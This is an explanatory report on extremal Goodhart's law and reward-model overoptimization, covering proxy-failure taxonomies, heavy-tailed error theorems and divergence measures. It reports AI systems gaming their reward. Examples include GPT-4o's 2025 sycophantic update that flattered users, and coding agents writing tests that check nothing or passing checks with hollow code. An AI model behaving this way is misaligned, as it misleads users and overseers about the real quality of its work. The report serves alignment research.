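# Extremal Goodhart and how far different search processes move from the data they started with

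## What extremal Goodhart says and why the search process matters

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks a goal in ordinary cases but stops tracking it in extreme ones. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. AI researchers took up the remark because they usually cannot train a system directly on what they want, so they train it on something they can score. In this report, V is the goal and U is the proxy, the measurable stand-in for V.

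In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that wants successful research (V) and counts publications (U). At first, raising the count improves the research. But time is limited, and the staff stop caring whether a paper is original or significant and send journals variations on the same one. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

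Another example comes from language models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, partly using a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was sensible, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, so the signal from users' clicks may not have been the only cause.

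### Garrabrant's four variants

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's remark. In the extremal variant, the worlds where a proxy U is extreme may be very unlike the ordinary worlds where people saw U and the goal V go together. The example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a scout who picked on height alone would have picked Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Wadlow stood 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

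This doesn't show up in ordinary data, because people that tall are so rare that all of them could be terrible at basketball and the correlation across the population would barely change.

Goodhart's law has three other variants. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high U also selects for the error in U, so V falls short of what U predicts. In causal Goodhart, U and V correlate but raising U does not raise V, as when someone takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals learn which proxy is in use and exploit it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

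Regressional and extremal Goodhart are easy to confuse because both appear when someone selects for high U. Suppose U is V plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A case that scores four points above average on U will have an expected V two points above average, with noise accounting for the other two. At eight points, expected V is four points above average. Expected V rises only half as fast as U, but it keeps rising, so the option with the highest U is still the best bet. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that how far this holds for other kinds of noise depends on how often the noise takes very large values. In extremal Goodhart, expected V can start to fall as U rises, and selecting for U beyond that point makes the expected result worse.

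The difference is large enough that the essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to calling the regressional variant Goodhart at all. If seven-footers are better on average than people of 6 feet 3, height is as good a guide among the very tall as it was before, so the relationship has not collapsed. That objection seems right about Goodhart's original wording. The difference also matters in practice, because the sign of a broken proxy is V falling as U keeps rising, and a shortfall in V alone is poor evidence of that.

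*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Regressional error occurs within the range of the data, where we can measure it and correct for it. The extremal break lies outside that range, and weak optimization may never reveal it. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that the variants appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

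Writers have since used these terms more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the taxonomy to AI coding agents. Its example of extremal Goodhart is an agent told to maximize test coverage that writes tests which run every line but check nothing. It also counts as extremal 2,243 recorded agent runs that passed an automatic check with hollow code. Those fit Garrabrant's definition well enough. But its example of regressional Goodhart is an agent told to make code fast, which under hard optimization produces code that nobody can maintain, and that also looks extremal by Garrabrant's definitions.

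### Two ways for a proxy to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names two causes that would make a relation stop holding after it had held across thousands of cases.

One is that the proxy is too simple, either because there was too little data or because someone preferred a simple measure. Their example is a model that assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. As an invented example, suppose V = x − 0.1x² and all the data come from x between 0 and 1. A straight line fits those data to within 0.02 everywhere, which most analysts would accept. But the line keeps rising, while V peaks at x = 5 and returns to zero at x = 10, where the line predicts about 9. The same relation between x and V holds throughout, but the proxy omits the quadratic term, which matters at large x.

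The other cause is a change of regime, where the relation itself differs from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that may read systematically low above the speeds it was built for, which changes the relation between measured wind and wind damage at those speeds. They also mention the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone could learn exactly how wind speed varies with height within this layer and still be wrong above it. Wadlow's height also fits this cause, since it came from a disorder rather than ordinary growth.

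The causes need different remedies. Very precise data from the ordinary range could in principle reveal the curvature that the polynomial lacks, but readings taken in moderate wind can't show how the gauge behaves in a hurricane, however many there are.

### The search processes in plain words

A search process is any procedure for finding outputs, plans or policies with high U. A proxy with a bad region does no harm until a search process reaches that region, and the common search processes work quite differently from one another.

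Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by repeating this step, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models. The base model is the model before anyone optimizes U. Its base distribution is the range of answers it gives, with the probability of each.

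The usual U is a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score. Lambert describes the standard recipe in *Lecture 2*. An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores r such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so A should win about 73 percent of the time with a lead of one point and about 95 percent with a lead of three. The compared pairs are the proxy's training data, but the network also scores answers unlike any of them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the problem is that strong optimization pushes a model toward answers that were thinly represented in those data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

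Best-of-n is the simplest search. It draws n answers from the base model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest U. The model does not change, so the chosen answer is always one the base model could have given without any reward. Even a small n can be useful. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of four answers significantly boosted human preferences.

On-policy reinforcement learning changes the model. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the current version of the model, so each round samples from the model as updated by the last. Behavior that was rare at the start can therefore become common and then lead to behavior that was even rarer. Developers often subtract a penalty from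 the reward for drifting away from the base model.

Gradient ascent on an input starts with a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, finds the small change to them that would raise U fastest, makes that change and repeats. It needs no samples from a model after its starting point, and nothing in the plain version keeps the result near what a base model would produce. Reinforcement learning also uses gradients, but it applies them to the model's parameters and scores answers the model wrote.

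Tree search, evolutionary search and planning assemble candidates step by step or build on earlier high scorers, sometimes for many rounds.

### Three conditions for a failure

An extremal failure needs a region where U and V diverge, a search that reaches it, and a bad result there. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a worked example small enough to check by hand. A model can give three answers to a prompt, and U is a weighted mix of V and a spurious feature that is very strong in answer C.

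| Answer | Base probability | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

U is a good proxy for V on the base distribution. The two correlate at about 0.88 because nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, which U ranks correctly. But the answer with the highest U has the lowest V.

With the same numbers, a single draw has an average V of 0.74. Best-of-n raises the average to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4, because the samples nearly always include an A and rarely include a C. By n = 19 the average has fallen below that of a single draw, and at n = 100, when at least one C turns up 87 percent of the time, it is 0.47. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. It proves that, under broad conditions, when a single parameter controls the strength of the search, average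 V either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

Each condition can fail separately. The search reaches C less than 8 percent of the time if it stops at n = 4. If C has a V of 0.85, the search still ends up there, but very little is lost.

Something close to the low-harm case happened at OpenAI. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in an internal audit, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin", and the habit had spread to answers without that personality.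 Training had moved the model to where U and V diverged, but the result was a verbal tic. The flattery of April 2025 came from a similar kind of training and was much worse for users.

How bad a result is also depends on where the search began. In one of Neth's models, V is the sum of two goods, U counts only the first, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Maximizing U always ends at the same point, where V is about 4.25. That is a loss if V started at 6, but a small gain if V started at 4, even though the second good has gone to zero.

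Of the three conditions, only reaching the region where U and V diverge depends on the search process. The proxy determines where that region is, and the goal determines the value of the points in it. In *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart*, Garrabrant asked whether a point that reached a high U by local search has a lower V than a point that reached the same U by random sampling. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague tested this with a small neural network as V and a second network, trained on 50 of V's values, as U. They compared random points with points that had been through 50 gradient steps on U. At equal U, the gradient-optimized points had lower V fairly consistently. When they trained U to match the slope of V at the sample points instead of its value, the result reversed, and the gradient-optimized points had higher V. These were toy networks, with three hidden layers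 of ten neurons, so the results settle little about language models. But they do show that the loss in V depends on the search process and how the proxy was fitted, not just on the level of U.

Search processes are therefore best compared by how far they move from the base distribution or from the proxy's training data. These starting points are different, so a reward model trained on one model's answers may already be extrapolating when it scores ordinary samples from another model, before any search begins.

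## Whether proxies fail only at extreme values

Proxies fail on ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. But a proxy can be good on nearly every case anyone has seen and still be misleading at extreme values. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a small geometric example, and working through it with numbers shows how much the result depends on the search process.

### A correlation inside a disc

In the example, U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within a certain distance of the center are possible. Let both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and let the maximum distance be 5, so that U² + V² cannot exceed 25. The boundary removes only about 1 point in 5,000 and has almost no effect on the correlation.

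For a given U, V would average 0.8U with a standard deviation of 0.6, except that V can't exceed √(25 − U²). When U is 2, this limit is 4.6 and hardly matters. When U is 4.9, the limit is 0.99, far below the 3.92 that V would otherwise average.

| U | Expected V at that U | Random draws for an even chance of reaching that U |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 30 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 550 |
| 3.66 | 2.71 | 11,000 |
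| 4 | 2.59 | 130,000 |
| 4.5 | 1.98 | 90 million |
| 4.9 | 0.88 | 30 trillion |

Expected V peaks at 2.71. A search that draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U needs roughly ten thousand draws to reach that peak, and further draws make the result worse. Reaching U = 4.9 takes over 10¹³ draws, or about a year at a million draws a second.

Gradient ascent gets there almost at once. It starts at the center and takes steps of 0.1 in the direction that raises U fastest. Because U is one of the two coordinates, that direction is along the U axis, so each step adds 0.1 to U and nothing to V. After 50 steps, U is 5 and V is 0. V stays at 0 despite the correlation because the correlation describes how often different points occur, and gradient ascent doesn't use that information.

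However, the path depends on what the steps change. Suppose the search instead adjusts two independent inputs, x and y, with U = x and V = 0.8x + 0.6y. The correlation is the same, but now each step also raises V, and the search reaches the boundary after about 39 steps, with U at 3.90 and V at 3.12. If it then follows the boundary toward higher U, it still ends at U = 5 and V = 0. This is extremal Goodhart because V rises and then collapses, whereas the first version is causal Goodhart because raising U has no effect on V, so V never rises.

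### Random error and the thickness of its tail

Suppose that, unlike in the disc example, there is no hard edge, and U is V plus random error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome then depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Among values drawn from a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of those above 4 are also above 5. If the chance of exceeding t is instead 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, more than half are.

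In their setting, developers train a model to raise U while penalizing its KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the new and the base probability of an output, measured in nats. Developers hope that a model with a low KL stays where U is accurate. But if the error makes U heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy has an average U above the target and a KL below the limit.

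In this construction, the policy copies the base model nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output from the far tail. With a 1/t³ tail, the base model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³. If the policy produces an error above 1,000 one time in a hundred, the average error rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces an error above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), both policies raise the average by about 10 and have a divergence of about 10 nats, so going further into the tail doesn't reduce the divergence.

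Meanwhile, if V is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL divergence from the base model is small, and the shift goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, a strong term given that average V only ends up at the base model's level.

This part of the result doesn't need the error to be independent of V, but it shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find one. The paper suggests that U and the KL are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. It suggests the bad outcome is more likely when developers hold the KL to a fixed target, because making a rare exploit more severe then raises U with almost no increase in the KL. A language model with a limit on answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its U can't strictly be heavy-tailed, only close to it over the range that matters.

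Light-tailed error does much less harm. If the error is also independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then average V rises without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since U is V plus error, this factor equals e^(V/β) times e^(error/β). The second factor doesn't affect V because the error is independent of it, so V rises as much as it would if U had no error. For a normally distributed V with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average rises to 1/β. The error rises too, so U overstates V, but this is regressional Goodhart rather than extremal Goodhart.

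The same division appears if the search just keeps outputs with U above some threshold. With light tails, a very high U usually comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high error together, because a V or an error large enough to produce it alone would be much rarer. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, a very high U usually comes from an enormous error and an ordinary V. In that case, as the threshold rises, expected V increases at first and then falls back to where it started.

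If the error has the same distribution at every level of V, selecting on U can't push average V below its starting point, because a higher V always makes it easier to clear the threshold. But such an error can still make average V rise and then fall as U increases, which is the pattern that normally identifies extremal Goodhart. That pattern is therefore not quite proof of an extremal break. A fall below the starting point is better evidence.

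### Strong, weak and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by whether the proxy U still correlates with the goal V among the cases with the highest U. They call the outcome weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero, which makes more optimization useless, and strong Goodhart if it is negative, which makes more optimization harmful.

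Most of these results assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true value, V. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, expected V rises to a plateau as selection on the proxy gets stronger. With power-law error, such as error with a 1/t³ tail, expected V rises and then falls back to its starting average. When V and the error are both normal, the correlation between V and the proxy fades extremely slowly among the highest scores, and expected V keeps rising.

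For power-law error, they offer a rough rule that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between U and V. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top half. At 0.99 it means the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits apply when V has a hard maximum and the error does not. In an example where V also has a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error, harm starts only at around the top 1 in 4 million. If V has the thicker tail, the correlation at the top goes to 1.

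Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and revise the categories.

| Outcome | Correlation of U and V among the highest-U cases | Expected V as U rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
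| Strong | No condition | Goes to its minimum |

"Strong" has a stricter meaning here than before. The power-law example above counted as strong because of its negative correlation, but it now counts as weak because V only returns to its average.

In their benign case, V and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and V varies more than the error. For high U, expected V is then about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times U, so it keeps growing with U whatever the covariance. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. The example doesn't support so broad a conclusion. In a joint normal distribution, expected V is a linear function of U from the middle to the far tail, so this kind of dependence can't produce the departure from linearity that extremal Goodhart requires.

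In their strong case, V is exponential, the error is heavy-tailed, and the largest errors occur with the lowest values of V. Each tenfold rise in U then divides expected V by 10^(b−1), where b is now the power at which the error's density falls off. The divisor is 100 when b is 3 and 1,000 when b is 4. A larger b means a thinner tail, so a thinner tail reduces expected V more in this case, the reverse of the usual rule.

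*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from this line of work that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization, since the error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for anything better. It adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which is well supported because ordinary data contain very little information about far tails. The claim about the default is harder to accept. Strong Goodhart also requires something particular, that the biggest errors fall on the worst outcomes, and ignorance about the tail isn't evidence that they do.

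### When the error depends on the case

Assuming independent error makes proofs easier but describes real proxies poorly. Developers fit U in one domain, where its errors may look like noise, and the search may then move into another domain where the errors all go one way. The wind gauge that reads low in a hurricane has a systematic error there, rather than an unlucky draw from its usual error. In such cases the error has no single tail to measure, and theorems about independent error don't apply.

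In the disc example, U and V never differ by more than about 7.1, so the error is bounded and has the lightest possible tail. If the error were independent of V, maximizing U would also maximize V. Instead, V goes to zero, entirely because the error and V are dependent.

In a stranger counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. So U measures every case with V above 1 perfectly, and its errors elsewhere are light-tailed and average out to zero. As the threshold on U rises, nearly all the cases that clear it have V between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, because such errors are much more common than very high values of V. The paper gives the limit of expected V as 0. It should be 1, since the cases with V closest to 1 need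 the smallest errors to clear the threshold, but either way expected V stops rising. It would have risen without limit if the error had the same distribution at every V, so the search fails because the proxy is more accurate on the best cases.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed. If error were independent of V, that would rule out overoptimization, but earlier experiments at OpenAI had found V falling under continued optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence may explain the discrepancy, because outputs with high error may also have features that people dislike.

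El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence between the error and V can do unlimited harm. In their worst case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V, so checking its mean or variance would not reveal the problem. Only the tail differs, and it is thickest where V is lowest. Selecting for high U therefore favors cases from the thickest tail, and expected V goes to minus infinity.

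A proxy U can agree with the true value V almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome when optimized. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how often U must disagree with V before optimizing U can drive V to its minimum. In a finite world where no state is perfect, one disagreement is enough. Their example is a junction with two trains and two switches. V is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three of the switch settings and 0 for the fourth, which causes a crash. U matches V on the first three but gives the crash 1.0. If some states are perfect, U has to be wrong about all of them and one more. In a continuous world, a harmful U exists at any rate of disagreement above zero, because U only needs a sufficiently thin spike at V's worst point.

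These are existence results, and Winter Cross's informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, accepts that the spike is unnatural and that the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one. A stronger guarantee would also exclude the spike. If U and V never differ by more than δ, maximizing U gives a value of V within 2δ of its maximum. But developers test a proxy on samples, which are likely to miss a thin spike.

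### Goods that the proxy leaves out

Scarcity is a less contrived reason for error to grow with optimization. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. V increases with every attribute, while U increases with only some of them.

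The first result is that if the search settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy U is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above that value, the search could still raise U by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that U includes, so it would not have settled.

One of their examples is a content recommender. The true objective, V, is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy, U, counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so V is 16. If the optimizer raises the first pair and lowers the second, keeping the values within each pair equal, V rises to 20 when all four are at 5. V then falls to 14.1, below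 its starting value, when diversity and well-being reach their floor of zero.

The turning point is far from an extreme. U starts at 2 and could reach 14.1, but the trade lowers V once U passes 10. If the system had started with all four attributes at 5, the first step would have lowered V.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that V is sure to rise within some neighborhood of the start if U counts the attributes that matter most at the current margin and the optimizer wastes nothing. They suggest updating U as the search leaves each neighborhood. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its marginal value, and people use proxies because they can't do that.

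Their main theorem gives a condition, compactness, under which the eventual damage has no limit. Compactness means roughly that, for any chosen level of V, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. When this condition holds, V ends up below any chosen level if the minimum of some attribute missing from the proxy is low enough.

Neth finds this condition, compactness, both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it depends on a proviso about floors, and real floors may be high enough to stop the damage early. In Neth's model with two goods, for example, V could end slightly above its start. It is too strong because it excludes any V with a lower limit. Compressing V into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states breaks compactness, but the optimizer of U still ends in the same bad state, so compactness can't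 be what makes proxy optimization harmful.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state that maximizes V has some missing attribute above its floor. It implies that maximizing U never maximizes V. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. Under Actual Balance, maximizing U eventually leaves V below its starting point.

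These conditions are more plausible than compactness, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If losing a certain good would make things worse than they are, and the search will eliminate that good, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The results also depend heavily on the premise that lowering a neglected good always frees resources, but a department that exhausts its staff to publish more may soon publish less. Neth points out that the results concern the long run and don't establish how quickly a search gets there, so they can't show whether a limited search goes far enough to do harm.

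A proxy that leaves out no goods can still fail. Neth notes that its weights might be wrong, and Cross and colleagues take up that case. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. For any efficient state, there is a U that increases with every attribute and has its maximum there. In their restaurant example, U increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still be highest where satisfaction is zero and the kitchen makes as many meals as possible.

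### Failures on ordinary cases

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts probability toward outputs with high U while V gets worse. The outputs don't have to be unusual to meet this definition, and several kinds of failure don't require extreme values.

Regressional Goodhart appears as soon as selection on the proxy begins. In the disc example, a point with U = 2 has an expected V of 1.6, even though the boundary has no effect at that level.

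Causal failures can be much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a very valuable terminal goal and an instrumental goal that is useful only as a step toward it. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long time in a third state. If U gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average U stays there forever. Arriving at the instrumental goal is a good sign when the agent is on its way to the terminal goal, but it stops being one once U rewards it for its own sake. No state in the example is unusual, and the misplaced reward is small. *Goodhart Taxonomy* had no good AI example of causal Goodhart in 2017, and this seems a fair candidate.

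Some errors are rare but still frequent enough to find by sampling. In the three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the bad answer C has a U only slightly higher than the best answer's, and anyone who read a few hundred of the base model's outputs would have seen C.

A bad output can do harm without having the highest U. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers reinforcement learning that makes outputs with above-average U more likely. If a bad output scores above the current average but below the best output, training can make it common before the best one. The average then rises to around the bad output's score, and the model can stall there, which delays the improvement in V. Checking only the highest-scoring outputs would miss this error.

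An extreme value of U can come from an ordinary input. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. U underestimated this effect, but its correlation with V was still 0.8. They drew 100,000 values for the size of the recommender's adjustments. V was highest at 0.31, where it reached 56,539, while U was highest at 0.19, where V was only 986. The 0.19 was an ordinary draw, about half a standard deviation below the distribution's median on a log scale.

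## How to measure how far a search has moved

A search's distance from the base distribution can be very different from its distance from the proxy's training data. Suppose a base model answers in prose 99 percent of the time and in verse 1 percent of the time, and the proxy is a reward model trained only on comparisons between poems. A search that raises verse to half of all answers moves far from the base distribution, but toward the cases where the reward model is most reliable. With no search, the distance from the base distribution is zero, but 99 percent of the answers are prose, which was absent from the reward model's training data.

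Real experiments contain milder versions of this gap. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) fitted a small reward model to a dataset of preferences between answers, but their base model had learned from a separate dataset of example answers. Developers usually measure distance from the base model because they can compute the probability it gives to any output. A reward model doesn't show how common an output was in its training data. But staying close to the base model helps only if U is accurate on the outputs that model tends to produce.

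### What "outside the distribution" can mean

Under the strictest definition, an output is outside the distribution if the base model could never produce it. This definition is useful for a traffic simulation, where ordinary drivers never do certain things, but nearly useless for language models because they normally give every possible next token some probability above zero.

Low probability is a more natural test, but the probability has to be compared with something. Any particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and 100 heads in a row is no less likely than any other sequence. Almost every long answer from a language model is also extremely improbable. A more informative measure is how much more often a kind of output appears after the search than before.

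A geometric test uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction at a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

Checking whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the data works well in two dimensions but badly in a thousand. A point inside the hull must lie between the lowest and highest data values on every coordinate. With 1,000 data points, a new point from the same source has about a 0.2 percent chance of falling outside the range on any one coordinate. But with 1,000 independent coordinates, it has only about a 14 percent chance of staying within the range on all of them. Its chance of falling inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the box those ranges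 define.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun cite a theorem in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. New points are likely to fall inside the hull only when the data contain more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, over 99 percent of the volume is in the outer 5 percent of the radius. When there are more dimensions than data points, the hull is flat, like a line segment on a page, so a new point almost never lands in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the test useless in that case.

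Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using features from a standard image-recognition network. With 10 of the network's 512 features, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 30 features, only 1 percent did. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so falling outside the hull is not a reliable sign of trouble.

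Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the raw features exaggerate the number of dimensions. Compressing a network's internal activity to eight numbers, or even four, left its accuracy almost unchanged, and most test images were inside the hull in that compressed space. Even there, closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. The experiments used small networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the results may not carry over to reward models. Still, they suggest that a better test for a proxy is how close an output is to the training examples in the features that U depends on. The earlier description of extremal Goodhart as extrapolation makes most sense if extrapolation means being far from the training examples in those features.

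### KL and chi-squared divergence

KL and chi-squared divergence both compare probabilities before and after the search. If p is the new probability of an output and q is its base probability, then

KL = the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outputs, and

χ² = the sum of p × (p/q) over all outputs, minus 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Both are zero when nothing has changed.

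In the earlier example with three answers, the base model gives A and B 49 percent of the time each and the bad answer C 2 percent of the time. If training raises C to 50 percent and lowers A and B to 25 percent each, C becomes 25 times as likely as before, and A and B each become about 0.51 times as likely. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 25 + 0.5 × ln 0.51, or 1.27 nats. Chi-squared is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 0.51 − 1, or 11.8.

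The difference grows when C starts out rarer. In each row below, training raises C to 50 percent and lowers the other answers in proportion.

| Base probability of C | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.27 | 11.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.91 | 2,500 |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 250,000 |

Making C ten times rarer adds only about 1.15 nats to the KL, but it multiplies chi-squared by about ten.

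*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives general bounds that show why this matters for heavy-tailed error. The KL bound on average error depends on the base model's average of e^error, which is infinite if the error is heavy-tailed, so even a small KL does not guarantee a small average error. The chi-squared bound requires only that the average squared error be finite.

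In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, the policy with a KL of only 0.0003 nats had a chi-squared of about 100 million, because it produced outputs with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸ once in 100,000 times. With that error distribution, any policy that raises the average error as much as that one did must have a chi-squared of at least about 300.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

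With the same three answers, two policies can have the same KL but different average V and U. A policy that always gives A has a KL of 0.71 nats, and so does one that gives C 34 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. Average V is 0.90 for the first policy and 0.63 for the second, compared with 0.74 for the base model. Average U is 0.62 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Chi-squared does distinguish the policies, at 1.0 for the first and 5.3 for the second.

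A policy's KL from the base model can also come from changes that have nothing to do with U. Suppose the base model chooses between American and British spelling at random for each of 15 words in an answer. A model that always chooses American spelling has a KL of 15 × ln 2, or 10.4 nats, even if the reward model ignores spelling. Best-of-n would need about 90,000 draws to reach the same KL, and it would be selecting very strongly for U. Chi-squared has the same problem. Its value for the spelling change is 32,767, so a strict limit on chi-squared would rule out a harmless change.

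*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overoptimization appears in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The same KL can mean quite different amounts of optimization in the two methods, because reinforcement learning can drift in ways that don't raise U, while the KL in best-of-n comes from selecting for U.

A policy can also lose much of its variety while its KL stays small. If it produces only outputs from a set with base probability p, in their original proportions, its KL is ln(1/p). Restricting a model to a set with base probability 0.001 therefore gives a KL of only 6.9 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) warns that a model under a reverse KL penalty can still collapse onto a few high-reward patterns. Reverse KL is the version defined above, which averages over the new distribution. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports that most practical implementations of reinforcement learning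 from human feedback (RLHF) still use it.

### Small changes in action and distant states

An agent that acts repeatedly can also move by spending its time in different states. At each step it is in some state, such as a patient's blood sugar level, and its policy gives the probability of each action. Two agents whose policies are very similar in every state can still spend their time in very different states.

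Suppose a base policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of permanently leaving a safe state, and training raises that to 2 percent. The KL between the action choices in the safe state is only 0.004 nats. After 100 steps, the agent has a 37 percent chance of still being safe under the base policy and a 13 percent chance under the new one. The KL between these two outcome distributions is 0.14 nats, 35 times as large.

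An occupancy measure captures this difference. It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, usually giving later steps less weight. A policy's average U is the average of U over its occupancy measure, so this is the distribution that matters for optimization.

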